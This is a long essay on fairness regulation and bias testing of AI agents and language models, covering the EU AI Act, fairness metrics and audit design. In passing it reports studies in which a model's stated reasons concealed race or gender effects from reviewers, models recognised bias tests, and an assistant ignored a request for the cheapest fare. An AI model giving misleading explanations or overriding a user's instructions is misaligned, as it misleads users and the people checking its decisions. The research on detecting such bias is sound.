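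At this point, evaluators also regain much of what they lost with the general model. The employer knows the task and roughly what the applications will look like, so it can settle on one set of instructions, test them on past applications, and give the same materials to a second evaluator to check. Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI raises the familiar regulatory concerns when employers use it for hiring, and they think regulators should look mainly at uses. EU law already allows for this. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent and the other company's model it is built on as separate things to regulate. The model falls under its own chapter of the AI Act, and the agent falls under the high-risk rules if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

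If this reply is right, Boine and Rolnick's objection is mainly about who can comply. They expected most organisations using these models to be local public bodies without the money or skills to adapt them. Such users might ignore the rules, avoid high-risk uses, or do the technical work themselves. The first outcome is plausible, given that employers in New York could decide for themselves that the audit law didn't apply.

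The reply also works only if the law counts the user as a deployer. The final Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, leaves out anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". Suppose someone asks a general assistant to find a plumber, and it reads reviews, ranks three self-employed plumbers and books one. The European Commission would classify an online platform's tool for ranking tradespeople for its customers as high-risk, because the ranking affects people's access to work. The private customer has supplied much the same purpose but isn't a deployer. Only the assistant's provider could owe the duties, and a consistent exclusion would remove them.

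### A decision that nobody planned

The reply is weakest when the user gives the agent a purpose that isn't listed in Annex III, but the agent does something listed to achieve it. Suppose a manager types "get our website redesigned by June for under €10,000". The agent searches portfolio sites, compares a dozen freelancers, writes to three and hires one. The manager asked only for a website, and the vendor sold the agent for office work and consistently excluded recruitment. Yet the agent has chosen one self-employed person over eleven others, and Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people.

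Under the European Commission's draft, an agent that chose a freelancer by portfolio and reviews probably stays outside the high-risk rules, because the draft emphasizes intended purpose. It counts an agent's linked actions together only if they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and nobody intended one here. The vendor also had to classify the agent before selling it, perhaps months before it looked at any freelancers. But part of the draft supports the opposite conclusion. A system for comparing bids isn't high-risk just because some of the bidders are sole traders, but its use must not result in a "de facto selection" of the person instead of the proposal, and this agent seems to have selected a person.

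The Commission could close this gap by treating every capable office agent as high-risk, whatever uses its provider excludes. Vendors would then have to test for every use an agent might end up serving, which is the impossible task that Boine and Rolnick described. A more workable rule might require the agent to stop and ask for approval before it chooses between people for work, credit or housing. The choice would still be high-risk if the manager approved it, because human involvement doesn't affect classification, but the manager would have knowingly supplied the purpose.

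Such a rule depends on the agent noticing that it has reached one of these choices. That should be easy when it is sorting job applications, but harder when it is sorting web designers by their reviews, because that looks a lot like ordinary shopping.

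## Who is the affected group when an agent acts for anyone?

The agent arranging a website redesign compared a dozen freelancers and wrote to three. The other nine probably never heard about the job, so they couldn't apply or complain about losing it. Fairness rules written for single-purpose systems do little for people like them, because they assume somebody can name the affected group before the system runs. How badly that assumption fails depends on whether the agent is dealing with applicants, its own users, strangers or the public.

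### Where the law needs a group

The result of a disparate impact claim can change completely depending on which group of people is used to calculate the selection rates. The office agent wrote to 45 men and five women about a vacancy. If its résumé bank holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the contact rates are 0.045 and 0.005, and the women's impact ratio is 0.11. Suppose, though, that the agent's search terms brought up only 80 men and 10 women. Among those 90 people, the rates are 0.56 and 0.50, so the ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. This second calculation leaves out the effect of the search terms, which had already excluded 920 men and 990 women.

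The EU's AI Act relies on a known group in three articles. *Article 10 data and data governance* requires the data behind a high-risk system to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and to suit the setting where it will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to tell the deployer, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using the system.

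In that assessment, the deployer lists what the European Commission's *Article 27* page calls the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected". The deployer uses the provider's information to describe the risks to each group, and says who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It sends the results to a regulator and has to update them if they go out of date. Each step depends on the one before. If a provider can't say who its agent will affect, it can give the deployer little useful information about the risks to them.

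Many deployers won't have to do this. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these public services. A city council that used a high-risk agent to fill a vacancy would therefore need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same agent wouldn't.

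### Applicants

An agent that screens job applicants fits the old assumption that the affected group is known, since the employer knows who applied. Researchers can test such an agent without demographic records by giving it the same CV under different names. Economists developed this method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

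*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back applicants with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. It was the only model that favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female names. An employer that switched models could therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

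Agents can also treat applicants differently before making any decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026) places hiring and lending decisions inside an agent's loop and measures whether the agent's requests for information vary with the applicant's identity. For example, two applicants might both reach the interview, though only one had to send extra documents. Selection rates wouldn't show this difference, but the employer knows who both applicants are and could still find it.

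### The assistant's own users

A personal assistant has no applicants, but it can still treat the people who use it unequally. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested this in 325,000 runs with 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the assistant recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. In most conditions it could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's emails. The researchers then calculated:

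gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area where the researchers had reliable results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

Some of this could be good service, since a rich traveller may want a better seat. It's also unclear which group is worse off, because wealthy users paid more but the assistants also recommended fuller insurance cover and higher-ranked universities to them. The clearest evidence of a problem comes from users who asked for the cheapest flight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the Gemini result isn't typical. The users were synthetic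 and each conversation lasted one turn, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

A real user would struggle to detect any of this because she sees only her own recommendations, and asking twice may not help. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. Gemini expressed a personal preference in 7% of the answers that recommended products, but ChatGPT did so in 79%, which could easily lead a user to mistake a fairly random pick for considered advice.

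The affected group here is everyone who uses the assistant, and only the provider can compare these users. None of the rules described so far clearly requires the provider to do so. New York's law covers hiring and promotion. The EU's high-risk list includes pricing health insurance, but an assistant that helps its user choose a plan doesn't set the price.

### Traits that the agent infers

The assistants could infer that Alex was rich from his emails, such as one about an investment portfolio. When Priyanshu and colleagues removed the profile and left only the inbox, the average gap for flights was still about a third of its earlier size. Restricting access to the emails sometimes widened the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read them all, probably because it opened the financial emails first and the others diluted their effect.

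Hiding a sensitive trait doesn't reliably help either. Hiding the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, but hiding other parts usually didn't. When employment details were hidden from GPT-5.5, its insurance gap rose 40%, from $122 to $171 a month.

Sex and ethnicity can leak in the same way. A name is the most obvious clue, and *AgentFairBench* describes an earlier study by Haim and colleagues in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. If an employer deletes the names, the model may still find clues in a university, a sports club or a style of writing. Its scores can vary with words that women use more often even if it never produces the label "woman", so an auditor cannot detect this by looking for a field called "sex".

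This makes it hard to know which groups to compare. Suppose an agent advances 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, for an impact ratio of 1.00. Among the same 400 people, it advances 180 of 300 native English speakers and 20 of 100 non-native speakers. Those rates are 0.60 and 0.20, for an impact ratio of 0.33. New York's audit would detect this disparity only to the extent that it also appeared by race or ethnicity. An auditor who suspected that writing style mattered could check for it, but the law doesn't require that check.

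### Traits that the law doesn't list

Even a perfect audit of the flight assistants might not reveal anything illegal, because discrimination statutes usually protect a fixed list of traits and wealth is rarely on it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of an online shop that finds that users of a certain browser will pay more, and raises their prices. Choice of browser isn't a protected trait, so discrimination law doesn't apply unless it stands in for one. The same goes for an insurer that charges more in a poor neighbourhood because more burglaries happen there.

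Some lists of protected grounds are broader. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "property" and "other status", which could cover wealth. But the Convention binds states, and most of these assistants belong to companies.

Adding wealth to the characteristics the statutes protect would help in cases like Alex's. It wouldn't help with groups that have no name, such as people who book late and write short emails, and a model can create thousands of these groups. An open-ended list would cover them, but auditors still wouldn't know which groups to compare, and many differences in treatment are reasonable. For instance, Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts that insurers need to distinguish between some risks.

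Part of the problem can be solved more simply, without considering groups. In one run by Priyanshu and colleagues, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago and the assistant recommended a $601 business-class seat, although a $91 ticket was available. That user has a good complaint regardless of what anyone else was offered. A legal duty to follow the user's instructions would cover that complaint, but it wouldn't help a user who only said "I have a meeting in Chicago", or anyone on the other side of the transaction.

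### People who never used the agent

When an assistant buys something, it also decides which sellers lose the sale. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected what shopping agents chose, and that the effect differed between models. A seller could therefore lose income because a provider updated its model. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong preference for items near the top of a list. It measures the influence of marketing cues as the extra amount a seller could charge and still be chosen.

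Neither effect is legally discrimination, because anyone might be at the bottom of the page, but either could become discrimination if some groups start lower down. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace that raises total sales by promoting popular brands and pushing well-reviewed products from small, minority-owned businesses far down the rankings. Ferrara argues that fairness research has too often treated people as isolated data points and missed harms that arise from how they are connected.

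Such harms are hard to see when they are spread across many separate customers. Suppose 10,000 households each ask the same assistant to choose between two equally good plumbers, one of whom has a foreign-sounding name, and the assistant picks that plumber 30% of the time. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.70, for a ratio of 0.43. Yet each household hired only one plumber, and that choice doesn't look suspicious by itself. A disparate impact claim has to challenge somebody's practice, such as an employer's hiring test. Here only the assistant's provider can see the pattern, and it didn't hire anyone.

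Agents can also hide the buyer from the seller. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and sends the goods to a parcel locker. A shop that can't tell who is buying can't charge more by race or postcode. But if its practices put one group at a disadvantage, nobody can prove it, because its records don't show which group each buyer belongs to. People who can't afford such an agent would still be identifiable, and discrimination could concentrate on them.

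Real agents may fall between these two situations. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) removed every mention of occupation, lifestyle, possessions, demographics and finances from transcripts of simulated shopping. The remaining questions, reactions to prices and haggling still revealed information about the buyer. A shop might therefore learn enough to treat buyers differently but keep too little information for a court to establish that it did. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their argument holds only if the agent is truly anonymous.

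Other strangers lose out without anyone choosing against them. If a dozen flat-hunters use agents that answer adverts within seconds, and the landlord replies to people in the order they wrote, a tenant who writes her own emails may never get a viewing, even though each agent has only done what its user asked.

### The public at large

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and 10% of patients lose their appointments. If men, women and every ethnic group are all affected at that same rate, all the impact ratios are 1.00 and a fairness audit would find nothing wrong.

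An impact assessment wouldn't do much better. The affected group would be everyone who uses the hospital, which doesn't help a deployer decide whom to protect. Article 27 also concerns use "in line with its intended purpose", which for an office agent doesn't include attacking hospitals.

It would be unfair to fault the drafters for this, since they wanted to prevent unequal treatment and could leave hacking to criminal and cybersecurity law. But a buyer or legislator might mistake a good bias audit for evidence that an agent is safe in general.

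### Finding the affected people afterwards

One reply is that nobody needs to name the affected people in advance, because software can record an agent's searches, messages and purchases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a record *decision–action lineage*. It covers the source data, each inference and decision, the action and its effect, and every handoff between agents. For the website job, a complete log would name all twelve freelancers, including the nine who heard nothing, while a human manager browsing portfolios would leave a less complete record.

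Logs would also work well with the EU's impact assessments. A deployer could first list its best guess of who will be affected, then use the logs to correct the list after a few months, as the duty to update the assessment already implies.

But the log has to cover the people the agent passed over. In the résumé bank example, the agent found 90 people and contacted 50. Somebody would need the search terms and the bank's own records to count the 1,910 people the search missed. They would also need to know everyone's sex or ethnicity, which few people put in a portfolio or a plumbing advert. The provider could guess from names, as some New York auditors did in breach of the rules, but it would then hold guesses about the ethnicity of people who have never used its product.

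Privacy law exists partly to stop organisations from keeping such files. EU law puts ethnic origin and health among the "special categories" of data that organisations generally may not process. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2020 that methods for finding discrimination tend to assume that organisations hold this data, though many may not be allowed to.

The EU has since relaxed the rule. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, also added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows providers and deployers of any AI system or model to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Outside the duties on providers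 of high-risk systems, the article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

These are sensible privacy safeguards, but they make later claims harder. A freelancer who complains after two years may find the data is gone. The limit on sharing could also stop an employer and a vendor from combining their halves of the record.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest, mainly with fraud in mind, that agent providers keep audit trails and release them only when a judge agrees. That would protect users and help someone who already has a case, but the nine freelancers don't know they have anything to take to court. It might help them more to make providers calculate selection rates from their own logs and publish only the totals. This could reveal the pattern in the 10,000 plumber bookings without exposing any household, but the provider would still have to ask the plumbers about their ethnicity or guess it.

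## Can group-by-group metrics test a general-purpose model?

If the company behind the plumber-booking assistant did learn every plumber's ethnicity, it could sort its 10,000 bookings by group and compare the rates. This slice metric would work well because every booking ends in the same kind of choice. But the assistant also summarises contracts, writes children's stories and explains how to roast coffee, and it's much less clear what the company should count in those tasks.

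### What three common definitions need

Three of the best-known definitions of a fair decision use the same symbols. Ŷ is the system's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y is the correct answer, and A is the person's group. P(E | F) is the probability of E among cases where F is true.

*Demographic parity* requires the system to select every group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

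This is the same as an impact ratio of 1.00. Evaluators need a decision and a group label for each person, but they don't need to know the correct answers.

*Equalized odds* compares only people with the same correct answer:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

In hiring, capable men must have the same chance of an interview as capable women, and unsuitable men the same chance as unsuitable women. Evaluators therefore also need to know which applicants were capable, but employers rarely find this out about the people they reject.

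Equalized odds and parity in selection rates can conflict. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, 120 of the men and 80 of the women could do the job, and a tool advances exactly those 200 people. Equalized odds holds because the tool made no mistakes about either group. But the selection rates are 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, so the impact ratio is 0.67. To reach parity, the tool would have to reject men who could do the job or advance women who couldn't.

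*Counterfactual fairness* is about one person at a time. The system should treat her as it would have if she had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X is what the system can observe about her, and U is everything in her background that her group didn't cause. A←b means changing her group to b and letting the consequences follow. If she had been a man, she might have chosen a different degree or taken less parental leave, so her CV would differ in more than the name. Evaluators need a decision, a group label and a causal model of all those consequences. *AgentFairBench*, which swaps names on otherwise identical profiles, states that it doesn't claim to meet this standard.

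A CV scorer produces a decision, but if a model writes a paragraph about each applicant instead, somebody has to decide what counts as a "yes" before any of these formulas can apply.

### Is a fair language model impossible?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the strict sense of definitions like these. They find an obstacle to each of the main technical approaches to fairness. Some obstacles are logical, so no amount of data or money would remove them. Others are practical, and an evaluator can avoid many of those by testing only one use.

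The simplest approach is to hide the sensitive trait. In 2019, after married couples noticed that Goldman Sachs's Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, the bank said it didn't consider gender. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of applicants, but the text used to train a language model has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer removes Portugal to hide her national origin, the reader loses the hint that she speaks Portuguese, the language of Brazil. This is a severe practical obstacle, because a developer who removed every such clue would have little useful text left.

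An employer can still strip names from the CVs it gives a model, but *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that other clues to applicants' ethnic and cultural background remain. That doesn't prove that the clues change decisions, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. In that study, 18 models ranked eight demographic groups in fairly similar orders when the only clues were subtle cultural markers in anonymised CVs.

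Applying group measures such as demographic parity to a general-purpose model poses a logical problem, because they describe how a system treats a particular population and the model has no particular population. Suppose a tool advances everyone with a degree and no one else. In a city where half the men and half the women have degrees, its impact ratio is 1.00. In a city where 60% of men and 40% of women do, its ratio is 0.67. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population. A tool that advanced everyone would pass on every population, but it would be useless for selecting people.

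Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Two people can be equally good candidates for a warehouse job but very different candidates for a teaching job, so each task needs its own measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness needs a new causal model for each task, and building even one is hard. An evaluator could in principle do this work for every task, but in practice there are too many tasks to finish.

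Another approach removes sensitive information from the model's internal representation of a person. A lender may want that representation to contain no information about an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs it to include whether a patient is pregnant. One fixed representation logically can't satisfy both. A developer could avoid the conflict by editing the model separately for each task, but Anthis and colleagues considered this infeasible with current methods.

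Some fairness measures for search engines concern websites instead of users, and assess whether each site gets a fair share of visitors. These still make sense when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the model may answer without sending anyone to the sites it learned from. The sites then have equal shares only because none of them gets any visitors. The measure fails logically here because it only covers how visitors are divided.

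The last obstacle is that fairness doesn't *compose*, meaning that two fair steps can make an unfair whole. This matters most for agents, which chain several steps together. For example, two filters might each assess the same 100 men and 100 women and approve 50 of each, with applicants having to pass both. If the filters approve the same 50 men but overlap on only 25 women, 50 men and 25 women get through. Each filter has an impact ratio of 1.00, but the combined process has a ratio of 0.50. Better data wouldn't change this, because the problem is a logical one.

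The paper's title overstates its argument, which Anthis and colleagues acknowledge they didn't develop mathematically. They show convincingly that no test can certify a general model as fair for everything. But most of the obstacles they describe shrink once a tester specifies the task and the population, and they recommend tests designed for specific contexts.

### How many cases would broad coverage take?

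A developer might accept that no certificate can cover everything and try to test as many uses as it can. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale.

Local Law 144 uses two sexes and seven race and ethnicity categories, which makes 14 combinations. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%, the point at which the impact ratio is exactly 0.80. The usual formula for the number of cases per group is:

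n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Fourteen groups of 385 cases each require about 5,400 cases to test one task in one language with one set of tools. Testing 50 tasks in three languages with four tool configurations means 600 set-ups and about 3.2 million cases. These inputs are only an illustration, and 50 tasks is few for a general model.

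Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* divided the spread between six groups by the difference between two runs of the same test and wrongly treated the result, about 2.4, as substantial disparity. *AgentFairBench* later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the model treated all six groups alike, because the highest and lowest of six noisy numbers are usually further apart than two picked at random. For New York's 14 categories, the same formula gives about 3.

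Running 3.2 million cases would cost surprisingly little. *AgentFairBench* costs less than $10 per model to run and collected about 2,000 decisions from each model on average. At that price, 3.2 million short decisions would cost at most about $16,000, though long agent runs would cost far more. One university-led team, whose results are discussed below, planned 1.49 million requests on hiring alone.

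Preparing the test is harder than computing the metrics. Somebody has to write 50 realistic tasks and decide what counts as a good outcome in each. Any test of equalized odds also needs correct answers, which are hard to define for a task like writing a children's story.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

A developer with limited time has to choose which tests to run, and that choice can determine which model looks fair. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in four experiments in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*.

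In one experiment on the choice of metric, researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made versions of each with a White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Five small language models summarised them. By ROUGE, a standard score for how closely a summary's words match a reference summary, every model did about equally well for all four groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest. Another language model then played a hiring manager who saw only the summaries. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White candidates at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones, although the résumés were identical except for the names. With Gemma-2's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%.

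To check whether the pretend manager was reacting to the names, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise résumés without names and added the names afterwards. Most of the bias disappeared, so it had mainly come from the summaries. In one pair of summaries by another model, the one for "Diego Hernandez" had a better ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris" but was about a quarter shorter, and only Harris got the interview. Comparing the length and tone of the summaries would have pointed to Gemma-2 as the fairer choice.

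The choice of attack also changed how the chatbots ranked. In *red teaming*, testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, often using a second model to write the provocations. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 hostile questions each and put the questions about women to four chatbots. Llama3-8B gave the most offensive answers overall, but it looked like the best of the four when only Mistral-7B's questions were used.

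Conversation length reversed another ranking. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when a hostile question about gay people came first, but the larger model was worse when the question followed a few ordinary exchanges about maths or health.

Users can also change the result by adjusting a model's settings. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 has a setting that controls how strictly it follows a prompt. At a low value, its pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women were about equally sexualised, according to an automatic classifier. At higher values, the sexualisation score for Latina women rose sharply while the others barely changed.

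The models were small and the manager was simulated, so the sizes of the gaps mean little for hiring today. The reversals matter more, because a company that must test for bias but can choose its own method could pick one that makes its model look less biased, perhaps without realising it.

### Do short tests predict behaviour in real tasks?

Many bias tests consist of short, artificial questions. One test gives a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "she" is. A model that picks the secretary has followed a stereotype.

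In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three such tests with three realistic tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for English learners. They ran all six on seven models, using the same 40 occupations and measures of gender bias. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every short test. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write stereotyped language exercises.

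The models are now old, and two of the researchers also wrote *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, so the two papers aren't independent. But a different team, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), has since found something similar with newer models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They ran ten published or purpose-built tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected bias. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the tests' agreement on which models were worst was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average.

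Guey and colleagues added six older or weaker models to check whether the tests disagreed because the original ten models were too alike to rank. Several individual tests became more consistent, as one would expect if the models now differed more, but the tests still didn't agree with each other. The researchers concluded that the tests measure different things, though with 12 to 40 questions per test, they couldn't rule out weak agreement.

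Even the direction of the bias differed between tests. When a model had to choose between equal candidates, it usually favoured women, and it chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When models wrote freely, they tended to reproduce the usual stereotypes. A buyer who compared vendors by a single bias score would therefore learn very little about which to choose for hiring.

### Bias that returns with a realistic prompt

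Even a test of the right task can mislead if the instructions are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants for technology jobs, varying only the cues to each applicant's race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts, racial gaps in interview rates stayed under 2% in four open models.

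The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2% to 11%. With the same details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9%. The bias always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The praise of diversity in Meta's text doesn't seem to explain this, because the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted those phrases.

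The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to write out their reasoning first, but it returned when they also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted this from the wording of the prompts.

Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, and each gave a plausible reason, so a recruiter reading them wouldn't have noticed the bias. This is a problem for rules that rely on human review.

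Their fix changed the model's internal activity. They compared this activity on prompts that differed only in race or gender, and took the average difference as a direction. When the model processed a real résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the gaps in the open models below 2.5% and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The edit also partly answers the objection about the lender and the doctor, because a company could switch it on for hiring and leave it off for medicine. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

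In a newer study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they fixed in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The researchers used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts of that kind, so the results don't show that bias with realistic prompts has gone away.

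Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a consistent gender gap in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five mostly older models in two recruiter roles. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions in both roles, by 1% to 3% on average. For GPT-4o-mini in the ordinary recruiter role, the difference was $899.

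Some of this gap came from wording, since the male versions had descriptions like "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role.

This result is compatible with *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which ten of 13 models called women back more often than men, although the two seem to conflict. The studies share only some of their models, but the same model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. An audit of interview decisions alone would miss the pay gap.

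### What model developers report

Developers of leading models publish a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, with each release. The bias section in one of Anthropic's recent cards covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). None of these evaluations measures whether the model selects job applicants or borrowers from different groups at different rates.

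The BBQ benchmark asks a model questions about two people without giving it enough information to answer, and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. Anthropic already reported improvements on BBQ in 2023. In the comparison by Guey and colleagues, current models mostly gave the neutral answer and BBQ detected almost no bias, but eight other tests did find bias. A good BBQ score is therefore still worth having, but it's weak evidence about bias in hiring. Anthropic also reports that its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity.

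Political bias gets more attention. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether models treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Fortune links such efforts to the Trump administration's procurement rules, which give AI companies a commercial reason to show neutrality. The groups in this test are political viewpoints and the outcome is answer quality, so the test has little to do with the selection rates in the older rules.

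### Testing one use at a time

Testing gets much easier once an employer has settled on a task and instructions. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) expect companies that deploy a model to test it in conditions close to the real setting.

The obvious method is a *paired test*, the name-swapping method that economists first used on human employers. Only pairs in which the two versions of a CV get different outcomes affect the result:

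gap = (pairs where only the first version passes − pairs where only the second passes) ÷ all pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs. Only the White-coded name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-coded name did in 443. Dividing the difference, 510, by 24,024 gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White-coded names.

Pairing also needs fewer cases. Suppose 15% of CVs pass only under a man's name and 5% pass only under a woman's, which is the same ten-point gap as before. By the standard formula for paired results, an employer would need about 155 CVs, each read twice, and could run the test in an afternoon. Comparing separate groups would take 385 people in each.

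This kind of test would be very difficult with human recruiters. Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies to measure discrimination, and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A recruiter who received the same CV twice might notice, and researchers could not rewrite a recruiter's instructions and run the experiment again. A language model is easier to audit in this respect, because an employer can change one sentence in the prompt and repeat the whole test.

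Paired tests can also find problems that don't show up in averages. If changing applicants' names makes ten women lose an interview and ten other women gain one, the selection rate for women stays the same, but 20 decisions depended on a name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports bias of this kind in résumé summaries, detectable only by comparing individual cases.

Experiments by Karvonen and Marks show that the test has to resemble the real hiring process. The employer should use its full prompt and measure the final decision and any suggested salary. It should also send the two versions in separate requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank candidates who were identical except for their names, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so a tie doesn't measure racial bias. In most cases, the models also identified such a request as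 a bias test when asked.

Candidate order also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more. A useful precaution is to plant a known bias in the data and check that the test finds it.

Names are imperfect signals too. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group behind each full profile. The models were almost always right for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic profiles, but for only 48% of Native American and 8% of White profiles, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that one model, OLMo-2, assumed users were White for almost every indirect cue. If a model doesn't pick up the cue, the test finds no gap, even though a clearer cue might reveal one.

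Paired tests have a more serious limit: they can miss disparate impact. Suppose a model marks down any CV with a career gap of more than a year. It treats Emily and Ryan identically when their CVs are identical, so the paired gap is zero. But if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, it will reject more women. The diploma requirement in Griggs created the same kind of problem, which can only be found by comparing selection rates for real applicants. The impact ratio is therefore still useful for a language model that screens CVs, and the employer should run both tests.

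The vacancy-filling agent is harder to test, but an employer could copy the résumé bank, insert matched fictional profiles, and count how often the agent contacts each one over many runs. The test would have to cover the whole process from the search to the interview, since steps that are fair separately can produce an unfair result together. *AgentFairBench* does not test a whole process, because each of its decisions comes from a single model call without any tool use.

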